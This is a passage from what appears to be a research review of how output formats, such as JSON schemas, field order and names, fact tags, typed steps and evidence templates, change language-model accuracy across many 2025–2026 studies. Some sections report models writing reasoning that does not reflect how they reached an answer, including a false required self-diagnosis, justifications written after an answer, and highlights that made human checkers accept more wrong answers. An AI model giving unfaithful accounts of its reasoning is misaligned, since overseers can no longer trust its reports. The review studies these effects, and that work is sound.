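The other remedy was a thinking stage before the formatted reply. It improved 43 combinations and worsened 11. At most 3% of the sentences in the thinking mentioned format, and the amount of thinking depended far more on the question than on the format. This supports the expectation that a reasoning model finishes most of its work before a label can interfere. Thinking did not help with the writing task, and its success on reasoning tasks is hard to judge because it can also lower the free-form score. For OLMo 3 7B, thinking lowered the free-form score on GPQA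 from 43.3% to 31.8%, perhaps because long reasoning ran into the limit of 8,192 tokens. A formatted score slightly below that reduced baseline is still well below the free-form score without thinking.

### Spare capacity and the length of the schema

Fan (*Capacity, Not Format*, 2026) proposes that how much formatting hurts performance depends on how much capacity a model has left after solving the problem. In the main test, which used 100 of the hardest problems from a competition mathematics benchmark, Fan prompted the model either to think step by step or to produce a long JSON object with fields for its understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach, each step with a verification, and the final answer. Because the JSON prompt was much longer, Fan added a control that required the same contents in ordinary prose.

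| Model | Simple prompt | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Sonnet's score did not change, while Haiku's fell by 36.2 points. The prose control accounts for 8.0 of those points, and the JSON itself accounts for the other 28.2. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, JSON changed no score by more than 4 points.

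Most of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. Fan allowed 2,048 tokens for each reply, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached that limit. Of those 49 replies, 45 were wrong. With 8,192 tokens, only 2% reached the limit and accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below the free-form score. Haiku writes long solutions even without a format. On problems both models solved, it used a median of 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet, so the extra text of the schema pushed Haiku over a limit that Sonnet rarely reached.

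GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for a loss of reasoning, because none of its replies reached the token limit and quadrupling the limit raised its score only from 34% to 36%. Fan attributes this loss to capacity competition, meaning that keeping track of brackets, quotation marks and fields leaves the model less capacity to solve the problem. If so, a longer schema should lower the score more. Fan tested this with three schemas that all left room for reasoning. GPT-4o-mini scored 58.3% with a single reasoning field, 47.1% with structured steps and 36.3% with the full schema, against 59.0% in free form. Haiku scored 90.3%, 86.0% and 55.3%, though the token limit affects its last figure.

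If the idea is right, weaker models should also lose more. Fan estimated each model's ability from its free-form accuracy on other hard benchmarks and found that models with lower scores lost more from JSON. The relationship was statistically significant, but it was based on four models and four benchmarks. Free-form accuracy also doesn't separate Haiku from Sonnet, which scored almost the same on the hard mathematics problems without a format. "Capacity" therefore means whatever makes a model lose less from the format, and no experiment here measures it directly. The longer schemas also differ in several ways at once, with more fields, deeper nesting and longer instructions.

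Sonnet's result is less reliable than it appears in the table. When Fan later repeated the test with the longest schema, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original run, while its scores in the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in Anthropic's service. But accuracy dropped only with the longest schema, so this is still a format effect of about 30 points.

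An even more capable model may still lose a little accuracy on problems near its limits. On 133 problems from AIME, an advanced school mathematics competition, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free form and 91.0% in JSON. It solved ten problems only in free form and three only in JSON, a difference that chance could produce (p = 0.092). Combining these results with those from 198 science questions gave p = 0.024, but Fan chose that combination after seeing the data. When Opus used extended thinking, its JSON score rose to 94.7%.

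Forced function calls did the most harm. A function call is a structured request to a piece of software, and a developer can force the model to reply with nothing else. Under that setting, GPT-4o-mini scored 10%, compared with 60% in free form, because it put its answer in the call without working through the problem first. When the call was optional, it used the function in only 8 of 100 replies and scored 57%. GPT-4o wrote reasoning alongside its call in 70 of 100 replies and also scored 57%, about the same as in free form. The function call harms accuracy by leaving no room for working, which fits the theory of restricted output formats. An answer-only JSON schema likewise cut GPT-4o's score to 17%, and adding one reasoning field brought it back to 58.7%.

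In Fan's version of delayed formatting, the model reasoned freely and then wrote JSON in the same reply. This recovered 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o scored 58.3%, above its free-form score of 53.0%, so the two-phase instruction probably improved its reasoning in addition to postponing the JSON.

Most of these comparisons use only about 100 problems, so each problem is worth about one percentage point. Averaging three runs on the same problems does not make the problems more representative. Sampling error could explain differences of 4 or 5 points, but losses of 20 or 30 points are far too large for that.

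### Small models and valid wrong answers

Ray studied models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In the main experiment, Ray gave 1,000 simple problems to each of three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. In one condition, the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other, constrained decoding enforced a schema that contained only an answer. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% and lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

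Most of that difference depends on whether correct answers in broken JSON are counted. Many of the correct answers in the prompt-only condition were in JSON that a program could not use. If such replies count as failures, the prompt-only score drops to 12.0%, and the schema lowers the score by 1 point instead of 8.7. The effect also differs by model. Qwen2.5 1.5B lost 20 points, while SmolLM2 1.7B became more accurate with the schema because it followed the prompt-only instruction so badly. The larger Qwen2.5 3B lost 15.3 points, and its usable answers fell by the same amount.

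In a second experiment, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and all its replies were valid JSON whether or not the software enforced the schema. Enforcement still cut the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. In 102 of the 104 failures with enforcement, only the duration was wrong. For example, one entry listed 180 minutes for a 30-minute request. Both conditions required the same object, so the drop is clearly an effect of the decoder. But the task involves little reasoning, and the errors look more like a fault in how this model fills the duration field under the constraint than a general loss of reasoning ability.

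Ray also compared several formats on four small models, with 20 problems of each type. The models scored 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema, 36.5% with a schema that put a short rationale before the answer, and 40.7% with delayed formatting. The sample is too small to rank the formats with confidence, but the order agrees with Fan's results. Models do better when they can reason inside the structure than when they must answer at once, and they may do better still when they reason outside it.

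### Why the studies disagree

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion to Lee and colleagues. He tested three open-weight models on 200 GSM8K problems, with five random seeds and thinking switched off. Each model answered in free form, then with JSON requested in the prompt, then with JSON enforced by constrained decoding. Requesting JSON helped two of the models, while constrained decoding had a more harmful effect than the request on all three. Constrained decoding alone lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points.

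The table below sets his results beside some of Lee and colleagues'. Negative numbers are gains.

| Study | Model and task | Format | Points lost to the request | Further points lost to the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Six open-weight models, three reasoning tasks | Four formats | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano, MATH-500 | JSON | 0.5 | −2.7 |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-5.4 nano, MATH-500 | XML | 2.7 | 56.7 |
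| Verma | Qwen3 8B, GSM8K | JSON | −4.2 | 1.2 |
| Verma | gpt-oss-20b, GSM8K | JSON | −5.7 | 4.4 |
| Verma | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | JSON | 3.4 | 25.3 |

The findings conflict less when each pair of model and format is examined separately. Constrained decoding reduces performance slightly for most pairs and severely for a few. Lee and colleagues' average loss of 1.6 points covers six open-weight models and excludes GPT-5.4 nano, whose drop with XML was larger than any Verma found. Because Verma tested only three models, one pair with a large drop largely determines the study's conclusion.

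The request did no harm to Qwen3 8B in Verma's experiment, probably because GSM8K is much easier than MATH-500, where the same model lost about 9 points when Lee and colleagues asked for JSON. Fan also found almost no effect on GSM8K. The prompts and schemas differed too, so difficulty may not be the only reason.

Token limits and schemas also explain why Claude Haiku 4.5 lost no points in Lee and colleagues' experiment but lost 36 in Fan's. Lee and colleagues used simple formats and allowed 8,192 tokens, whereas Fan's figure comes from the longest schema and a limit of 2,048. With a one-field schema, Fan found no loss for Haiku either. Verma nearly published a false result of this kind. In his first run, Qwen3 8B scored only 27.2% in free form because he had left thinking on and the replies ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. In a separate test without any format requirement,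 raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the same model's GSM8K score from 51.6% to 93.2%. An experiment that gives a long format and a short one the same tight limit will therefore measure the effect of the limit.

How answers are scored matters as much. Lee and colleagues accept a correct answer even when the format around it is broken. They first extracted mathematics answers with fixed rules, which gave an average loss of 10.1 points. When a model judged whether the answers were equivalent, the loss fell to 6.6 points, because the rules had missed many correct answers inside markup. Verma scored the same set of free-form replies with three different extraction rules and got results from 54.6% to 90.4%.

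A stricter scoring rule makes constrained decoding look better, because repairing the format then counts as a gain in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues count invalid output as wrong in both their proof and their experiments. They tested eleven open models with and without constrained decoding, keeping the prompt and required format the same, and found that constrained decoding matched or improved accuracy. Some of their constraints also specified the form of a valid answer, such as exactly four letters on Last Letter, and these raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points. They agree with Lee and colleagues that the remaining gap between reasoning in JSON and reasoning freely comes from the prompt. Their result is compatible with a small loss under lenient scoring, since the loss in Ray's main experiment is 8.7 points under one scoring rule and 1.0 under the other.

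None of this fully explains the drop in Llama 3.1 8B's score. A schema with no room for working could cause a drop of that size, but Qwen3 8B scored 93.9% under the same schema with thinking off, which would be surprising if it had to answer immediately. Llama also doesn't always do worse under a constraint. In another of Verma's experiments, enforcing a schema on its function calls left the share of correct calls unchanged at 55.5%. On the mathematics problems, Llama may have ended its working early or put the answer first, but the score alone is not enough to tell which.

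The experiments suggest that the request for a format lowers accuracy on hard problems more often than the decoder does, at least for open-weight models without a thinking stage. The decoder can do much more damage when it fails, however. The evidence for delayed formatting is more consistent than the evidence for either cause, since it helped in three studies with different models, schemas and scoring.

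### A format is not yet a self-report

A JSON reasoning field holds working that the model would often have written anyway, and it need not contain any statement about the model's confidence, method or intentions. The performance loss measured with a reasoning field and an answer field is therefore not a measure of the loss from self-annotation. A two-digit confidence tag adds far less syntax than Fan's longest schema, but it requires a judgement that none of these formats required.

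A format can also change a model's answers in ways that accuracy checks miss. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) compared replies in prose and in a data format to requests with many acceptable answers, such as "Name a tree". The average surprisal of the answers, a measure of how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 bits in prose to 1.58 bits in the data format. Taken individually, six of the 44 models shifted significantly, all towards the most common answer.

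Fan's prose control is the closest to required self-annotation. It has no special syntax, but it instructs the model to state its understanding of the problem, name its approach and verify each step. Compared with the simple prompt, it lowered accuracy by 8.0 points for Haiku and 8.6 for GPT-4o-mini and barely changed Sonnet's. The instructions to describe and check the work may have disturbed the two weaker models' reasoning, or the extra text may have used up tokens that Haiku needed. Because the prompt combines these instructions, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the loss.

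## Experiments on the names, order and purpose of fields

A developer can rename or move a field in a structured output without changing what information the output contains. Both versions have the same brackets and quotation marks, so these cannot explain a change in accuracy. These experiments therefore test whether a field also works as an instruction.

### Renaming the reasoning field

Le tested seven open-weight models on GSM8K and MATH-500. Every reply was a JSON object with a reasoning field and an answer field, enforced by constrained decoding. Le named the reasoning field either "steps" or with the full instruction to solve the problem step by step. The name appears once in the prompt, which describes the schema, and again in the key that the decoder makes the model write. Le varied the two places separately, with these results on GSM8K:

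| Model | "steps" in both places | Instruction in the key only | Instruction in the prompt only | Instruction in both places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 75.1% | 79.4% | 77.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.3% | 89.1% | 84.2% | 88.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.9% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 63.4% | 69.8% | 77.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 15.4% | 13.7% | 23.7% |
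| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5% | 48.5% | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.5% | 76.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% |

Changing only the enforced key helped five models and hurt two, and all seven changes were statistically significant. On MATH-500, only two models changed significantly, and both got worse. The DeepSeek model fell from 41.8% to 24.0%, and Qwen2.5-Coder 14B from 38.4% to 34.2%.

Putting the instruction in both the key and the prompt can have a different effect from the sum of its effects in each place. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy fell by 12.1 points with the instruction in the key and rose by 3.0 with it in the prompt, which add up to a drop of about 9 points. With the instruction in both places, accuracy instead rose by 8.0 points. Qwen2.5 3B's accuracy rose with the instruction in either place alone but fell by 2.0 points with it in both.

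A mismatch may explain part of this interaction. When Le changed the name in only one place, the prompt described one key and the decoder enforced another, which could confuse a model whatever the wording. In the two conditions where the names matched, six of the seven models scored 3.3 to 14.3 points higher on GSM8K with the instruction than without it. A mismatch isn't always harmful, though, since Qwen2.5 7B did best with the instruction in the key alone.

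The effect also depends on how the software picks tokens. In Le's main runs, which always took the most probable token, the key raised the DeepSeek model's GSM8K score by 6.4 points, but with random sampling it lowered the score by 13.4 points. The effects on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed. Le tried only one instructive name, which was much longer than "steps", so the results don't show whether its meaning or its length caused the effects.

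A schema can also attach a description to each field, and some models follow it even when it contradicts the prompt. In *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, Lin (2026) had models sort 48 short workplace messages into four categories, such as a conclusion followed by a reason. The category labels were invented words like "tomil" and "varek", so the models had to rely on the definitions. In one test, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) defined the labels correctly, but the field's description attached the same definitions to the wrong labels. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy dropped from 52.5% to 7.1%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model must often have followed the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 dropped from 100% to 73.3%, but GPT-4.1 lost only 2.9 points.

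### Adding a reasoning field before the label

In another test, Lin kept the correct definitions in the schema and added a required reasoning field before the label field. The table shows the five configurations that had room to improve and for which Lin reports results.

| Model | Thinking | Label field only | Reasoning field, then label | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 77.08% | 97.92% | 20.8 |
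| GPT-5.4 | none | 80.00% | 100.00% | 20.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | none | 53.75% | 77.50% | 23.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | none | 82.92% | 97.50% | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | medium | 81.67% | 99.17% | 17.5 |

The models without thinking improved because the field gave them room to reason before they chose a label. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning also improved, although it could already reason in its thinking stage. Thinking had not helped it at all without the extra field. If Sonnet had only needed more computation, the thinking stage should have supplied it. The field may instead have directed the model's attention to the definitions by making it compare them with the message just before it chose a label. Lin similarly attributes the gain to how the schema organises the relevant information.

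Another possible explanation is that the reasoning field helped by adding computation. The medium setting allows Sonnet to think, but the model may have thought very little about a message of one or two sentences, and Lin reports no thinking lengths. Lin also had no control in which neutral text of the same length came before the label. GPT-5.4 is evidence for this explanation, since turning on its thinking without a reasoning field raised its score from 80% to 100%, as much as adding the field did.

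The test set is also small, with only 48 messages. Sonnet's gain of 17.5 points amounts to about eight of them. Each category had 12 messages, so the field could have produced most of the gain by correcting one systematic confusion between two categories. Lin repeated each test five times, but always on the same messages.

### Answer first or reasoning first

Suppose a schema has two fields, "reasoning" and "answer", and the question is again 23 × 17. If "reasoning" comes first, the model can write 230 + 161 there and use it to reach 391 in "answer". If "answer" comes first, the model must produce the number straight after the question. If it writes 381, it can't go back and change it. In "reasoning", it may then work out the product correctly and contradict its answer, or it may state that 23 × 7 is 151 so that the sum comes to 381. Either way, the reasoning cannot have produced the answer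 and is at best a later justification.

Developers can reverse the order by accident. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, on dylancastillo.co, reports that accuracy dropped with one of Gemini's output modes because software sorted the keys alphabetically, which puts "answer" before "reasoning".

*Thinking Out of Order* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of order using 1,000 problems. Each problem required finding three or four numbers hidden in a long passage and using them in a formula. Qwen2.5 7B scored 91.8% when it wrote its reasoning before the answer and 29.4% when it wrote the answer first.

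Yu and colleagues also tested LLaDA 8B, a masked diffusion model, which doesn't have to write from left to right. It starts with a blank reply of fixed length and first fills in the positions it is most confident about, so it can settle its reasoning before an answer that appears earlier in the text. When the answer came first, its accuracy fell from 69.0% to 57.3%, a relative loss of 17%. The loss grew to 26% when LLaDA had to fill in its reply from left to right, which supports the idea that early commitment causes some of the harm. But Qwen's relative loss was 68%, so other differences between the two models must matter too.

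A model's justification can contradict the answer it follows. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly reasoned that the car has to be at the car wash. With a short prompt that asked it to go through the situation, task, action and result, the model answered correctly in all 20 trials. With the same instructions inside a product's prompt of more than 60 lines, it was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another. Jo attributes the failures to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer first. However, the long prompt differed in many other ways, and the experiment used only one question.

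Requiring a justification after the answer can still improve accuracy over requiring no reasoning. *Post-Reasoning* compared the two across 13 models and nine benchmarks, and accuracy was higher with the justification in 84.62% of the 117 combinations. Because the justification comes after the answer, the gain must come from the request for it, perhaps because the model prepares the explanation while it computes the answer. The gain also depended on the kind of text requested. On graduate-level science questions, models averaged 35.9% when they had to give a reason afterwards, 34.5% when they had to rate their confidence and 32.6% when they had to write a summary. Most gains were small. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, rose only from 34.3% to 35.8% on GSM8K. These results don't suggest that a later justification can replace working through the problem before answering.

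Putting the reasoning first does not always help. In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) asked two models with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about images. The models replied in JSON with a reasoning field and an answer field, and the instructions were the same whichever field came first. One task was to recognise when a sentence contradicts an image, scored by F1, which penalises both missed contradictions and false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL scored 79.2 with the reasoning first and 52.1 with the answer first. LLaVA 1.5 did better with the answer first, scoring 75.6 against 62.4.

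Field order can also change a model's biases without much changing its accuracy. In another of their tasks, the model had to pick which of two images matched a caption. With the answer first, Qwen2.5-VL was right 42.5% of the time when the first image was correct and 82.5% when the second was. With the reasoning first, the figures were 71.5% and 55.5%. The averages were almost equal, at 62.5% and 63.5%, but the model went from favoring the second image to favoring the first.

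Order may also affect answers to opinion questions. Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, had three models answer survey questions about affordable housing while playing people with specified political and housing backgrounds. When the models explained their choice before making it, 20.6% to 35.3% of their choices differed from those they made without an explanation. Each answer was a separate random sample, so some would have differed anyway.

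All these tests of field order, apart from some additional runs in *Post-Reasoning*, used models without a thinking stage or with thinking switched off. Reasoning models may lose much less when the answer field comes first.

### Structured self-critique

Some developers use a required field to make a model diagnose its own mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, tested this with Qwen3 8B on 100 questions that require facts from several passages. After a wrong answer, the model wrote a reflection and tried again, up to five attempts. In the free-form version, it reflected in its own words. In the structured version, constrained decoding made it choose one of five error types and write a rule for correcting the error. The types were looking in the wrong passage, failing to link two facts, inventing a fact, reasoning badly, and giving the right answer in the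 wrong format.

Accuracy was 50% with free reflection and 38% with the structured version. The model solved 23 questions only with free reflection and 11 only with the structured version, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059). It chose the formatting error in 96 of 100 first diagnoses, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis on every attempt. Zhou calls this "structure snowballing", in which the model keeps correcting the form of its answer and does not fix deeper errors.

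Zhou's explanation is that following strict format rules uses up capacity that a small model needs to find its mistakes. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) objects that Zhou doesn't measure this load. Its experiments test cases where a model should decline to use a tool. Constrained decoding turned 698 invalid replies into valid refusals, but none of the original replies contained a decision to refuse that the scorer had rejected only for its format. The constraint therefore produced refusals that the model had not decided to make.

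Strict grading may be a simpler explanation for many of Zhou's formatting diagnoses. The software compared answers with the expected text, so it rejected "Three" when the expected answer was "three centuries". The free reflection correctly described the answer as right, but the model repeated it unchanged. The structured reflection included an instruction to write "Three centuries", which passed. The formatting diagnosis was correct in that case, and Zhou acknowledges that strict matching made such cases more common.

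The conditions also differed in more than format. The model was told to look for the first error in its reasoning only in the structured version, and it was never asked for the five error types without constrained decoding. Zhou had also selected the questions by their results under free reflection, choosing 55 that the model solved on a retry and 45 that it never solved. Some results would probably have changed on a second run even with the same kind of reflection.

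### Whether the field contains a true report

One of Zhou's examples shows how a required diagnosis can be false. The model was asked whether the band Lawson or American Music Club has more members. On its second attempt, it correctly answered Lawson, but the software marked the attempt as a failure. The model then had to name an error, and none of the five types applied to a correct answer. It reported that it had looked in the wrong place and that American Music Club probably had more members. On the third attempt, it considered this claim, rejected it and answered Lawson again, which the software accepted. From the error types alone, it would seem that the model had found and corrected a retrieval error.

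Accuracy gains from reasoning fields do not show that the fields' contents are true. Lin's field may have helped by making the model consult the definitions, even if the reasoning written there left out what decided the label. A model may also decide before it writes its reasoning, even when the reasoning field comes first. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) sometimes predicted from a model's internal activity, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would use a tool. When they altered that activity and the decision changed, the reasoning often justified the new decision.

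A label can also be correct only because the model inferred it from an earlier answer. In *DERELAB* (2026), models answered whether a conclusion still held after new information, then labelled the information as strengthening or weakening it. A model that has just rejected the conclusion can easily infer the label "weakened". When the label came first, its accuracy dropped substantially for three of the six models tested, because they had partly been inferring it from their answers.

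Liang and colleagues propose testing whether an explanation is faithful by moving it after the answer. They argue that the answer should hardly change if the explanation reflects the model's real reasoning. But a model that uses its written reasoning should change some answers when it has to answer first, as Qwen2.5 7B did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. A model can also give the same answer in both orders because of a fixed bias. On one image-matching task, LLaVA's answers matched 98.7% of the time but were right only 0.8% of the time, because it almost always picked the first image.

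A more direct test would replace the text in the reasoning field with a different argument and check whether the answer changes to match. None of these experiments did this.

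## Experiments with tagged, typed and templated reasoning

A model can write anything in a reasoning field, but some formats control the reasoning itself. They may require the model to mark the facts it uses, choose a type for each step from a fixed list, or fill in a template with particular evidence. These requirements make the text easier to check and can also make the model do work it would otherwise skip.

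### Tagging the facts in a question

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) tests a method called highlighted chain of thought. The model first copies out the question with numbered tags around the key facts, meaning the phrases needed to answer it. It then reasons as usual, but puts the matching tag around every phrase that uses one of those facts. For example, if a question mentions 23 boxes of 17 pens, the model tags "23 boxes" as fact 1 and "17 pens" as fact 2, and tags both numbers again when it multiplies them.

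The prompt contains eight worked examples and an instruction to add tags. For comparison, the models also answered with ordinary chain of thought, using the same eight examples without tags. The experiments cover 22 tasks and five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4o was not tested on the last two groups of tasks in this table.

| Task group | Number of tasks | Average gain in points |
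|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 4 | 2.6 |
| Question answering and reading | 5 | 2.6 |
| Logical reasoning | 5 | 2.5 |
| Hard tasks, some with long inputs | 5 | 2.0 |
| Puzzles and mathematics problems with altered conditions | 3 | 9.0 |

The paper reports 11.4 points for the last group because it miscalculates one model's average; the individual scores give 9.0. These tasks are familiar problems with an added condition that changes the answer. In one, the model must find the largest value of ab²c³d⁴ when a, b, c and d add up to 10, with the added condition that a is 10 and the others are 0. With ordinary chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Flash ignored the condition and solved the familiar problem. With tags, it substituted the given values and correctly answered 0. The tags seem to help most when a model would otherwise overlook part of the question.

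Some of the gains come from getting the model to finish its reply, which raises its score without improving its reasoning. On AQUA, a set of algebra word problems, one Gemini model gave no final answer in 7.7% of its ordinary chains of thought but always gave one when it used tags.

Repeating the question can also help, even without tags. On 17 of the tasks, two Gemini models averaged 85.4% with ordinary chain of thought, 85.9% when they repeated the question without tags, and 87.2% with the full method. The tags would account for 1.3 of the 1.8 points gained. The standard deviation between runs was roughly 1 to 2 points, so this split is approximate.

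When Nguyen and colleagues also scrambled the tags in the worked examples, accuracy fell by 2.1 points but stayed 1.2 points above ordinary chain of thought. Correct tagging therefore matters, but it doesn't explain the whole gain. The rest may come from repeating the question, or the models may have placed their own tags sensibly despite the scrambled examples. In another test, the examples had tags only in the answers, to isolate the effect of those tags. Two of the larger models still added two or three tags to the question on average, so the test could not isolate the effect for those models.

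Models with only a few billion parameters did not benefit from the prompt because they could not place the tags properly. Training them on tagged solutions helped. Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 32.9% on five unfamiliar tasks after this training, compared with 16.7% after training on the same number of ordinary solutions and 21.3% without either kind of training.

### What the highlights do to human checkers

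Software can turn the tags into coloured highlights that show a reader which part of the question each statement uses. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether this helps people check answers. They gave 63 students ten responses each, with at most two minutes per response, and asked whether each final answer was right. Half of the responses in the pool had the right answer. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same responses with the tags removed.

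| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per response | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 54.8% | 72.2% |

People worked faster with highlights and were more willing to accept an answer. They would accept about 45 out of 100 wrong answers with highlights and 28 without. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, chance could easily explain the 6-point gain on right answers, but is much less likely to explain the 17-point loss on wrong ones.

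From these figures, highlights improve a checker's overall accuracy only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues expect a net benefit in practice because models are usually right. But the purpose of checking is to catch wrong answers, and highlights make people worse at that however accurate the model is. Both groups read the same reasoning, so the highlights must have made it more convincing without improving it.

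### Giving every step a type

Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to write its reasoning as a series of steps that look like Python function calls but are never executed. The model labels each step with a type from a short list for the task and writes the step's inputs and output. To calculate a patient's risk score, for instance, it lists the scoring rules in a step called "analyze_input". For each rule, it then extracts the relevant measurement from the patient's notes, converts the units, evaluates the rule and adds the result to the score.

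Leng and colleagues first trained the model, based on Qwen2.5 7B, on examples in this format. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct answers and for keeping to the format. They also trained a second copy to use ordinary chain of thought and compared the two on ten benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Ordinary chain of thought | Typed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Medical calculations with a formula | 75.9% | 83.6% |
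| Medical calculations with a list of rules | 38.4% | 43.2% |
| GSM8K | 90.5% | 90.9% |
| MATH-500 | 77.0% | 75.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 12.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 38.4% | 34.3% |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 62.0% | 61.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 53.1% | 51.7% |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | 71.4% | 76.2% |
| Average | 59.1% | 59.9% |

The average gain of 0.8 points comes from the two medical calculation tasks. On the other eight benchmarks, the model with typed steps is about half a point behind. The paper also reports a lead of nearly ten points on the tasks in its training data, but it compares the model with models of similar size that did not have the same training, so the lead does not measure the effect of the format.

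Even the gain on medical calculations may come from the training data. Claude models wrote all the examples with typed steps, but for the ordinary version, Leng and colleagues used a Claude model for only some tasks and the datasets' own solutions for the others, including the medical calculations. They also chose the problems for reinforcement learning partly by how often the model with typed steps could solve them, which may have favored that model.

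The results before and after reinforcement learning suggest that the training examples contributed to the lead of the model with typed steps. After learning from examples alone, this model led by 10.9 points on formulas and 11.5 on rules. Reinforcement learning, in which each model practises on its own solutions, reduced these leads to 7.7 and 4.8 points. The format may explain some of the remaining lead, since a fixed sequence of steps should make it harder to forget a rule. A fairer test would train both models on the same solutions, each in its own format.

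Leng and colleagues mainly wanted to make the reasoning easy to audit, and the evidence for this is stronger. In a structured audit, a person writes a check that software can apply to every answer. One check tested whether the model evaluated each rule exactly once. On the rule-based task, 14.0% of answers failed this check, and only 21% of those were right, compared with 47% of the answers that passed. Another check tested whether the model added up the rules correctly. 20.3% of answers failed it, and 26% of those were right, compared with 48% of the answers that passed.

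Some flaws hardly affect accuracy. On the formula task, 49% of answers failed a check for exact arithmetic, but they were correct about as often as the answers that passed. The benchmark accepts answers within a small margin, so minor rounding errors don't make an answer wrong.

The other kind, a typicality audit, needs no handwritten rules. Software uses only the order of the step names to estimate how common that order is for the task, without any data on which answers are right. With one such estimate on the formula task, the most typical third of answers were right 97% of the time and the least typical third 72%. This method is less dependable. When Leng and colleagues applied it to Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based task, the more typical answers were slightly less accurate, though chance could explain the difference.

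Both audits can find departures from a prescribed procedure, but they cannot establish that the model used the procedure to reach its answer. A failed check also does not necessarily identify the cause of an error, since a hard case may lead the model both to depart from the procedure and to answer incorrectly.

### Templates that demand evidence

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) use a template that requires specific evidence. Their agents answer questions about software by searching and reading its code, but cannot run it. In one task, the agent must decide whether two patches (small changes to a program) would give the same test results. Before writing a conclusion, it must state what each patch changes, trace what happens in each test, and give a counterexample if the results differ. In the comparison condition, the agent could reason in any way.

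One pair of patches shows how the template can help. Both were supposed to print the last two digits of a year, and one used a function called "format". When the agent reasoned freely, it assumed this was Python's standard function and decided that the patches were equivalent. With the template, it looked up the definition and found that the program had its own function with the same name, which would crash when given a number.

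Ugare and Chandra tested two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Task | Model | Free reasoning | Template | Average steps, free and template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170 difficult pairs of patches | Opus 4.5 | 78.2% | 88.8% | 10.1 and 28.2 |
| 200 patches compared with a known solution | Opus 4.5 | 87.0% | 93.0% | 19.7 and 37.8 |
| 200 patches compared with a known solution | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.5% | 20.7 and 43.2 |
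| 15 questions about code | Opus 4.5 | 78.3% | 87.0% | 10.8 and 19.7 |
| 15 questions about code | Sonnet 4.5 | 84.2% | 84.8% | 17.6 and 25.3 |
| 90 bugs, all located within five guesses | Opus 4.5 | 43.3% | 47.8% | not reported |
| 90 bugs, all located within five guesses | Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1% | 30.0% | not reported |

On the code questions, the template raised Opus's score by 8.7 points and made almost no difference to Sonnet's. (The paper's text gives Sonnet's score without the template as 85.3%, but its table gives 84.2%.) Each of the 15 questions is worth 6.7 points, so Opus gained little more than one question. The patch results are better evidence that the template helps because they use far more examples, and there Sonnet also improved, by 7 points.

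The template made the agents take roughly 1.4 to 2.8 times as many steps, and there was no control in which they took as many steps without it. Some or all of the gain may therefore come from reading more code. In one smaller test, Opus received all the relevant code at once, so it had nothing more to look up. The template still raised the share of bugs Opus located within five guesses from 55.6% to 63.9%, but the test had only about 40 bugs, so this is a difference of a few bugs.

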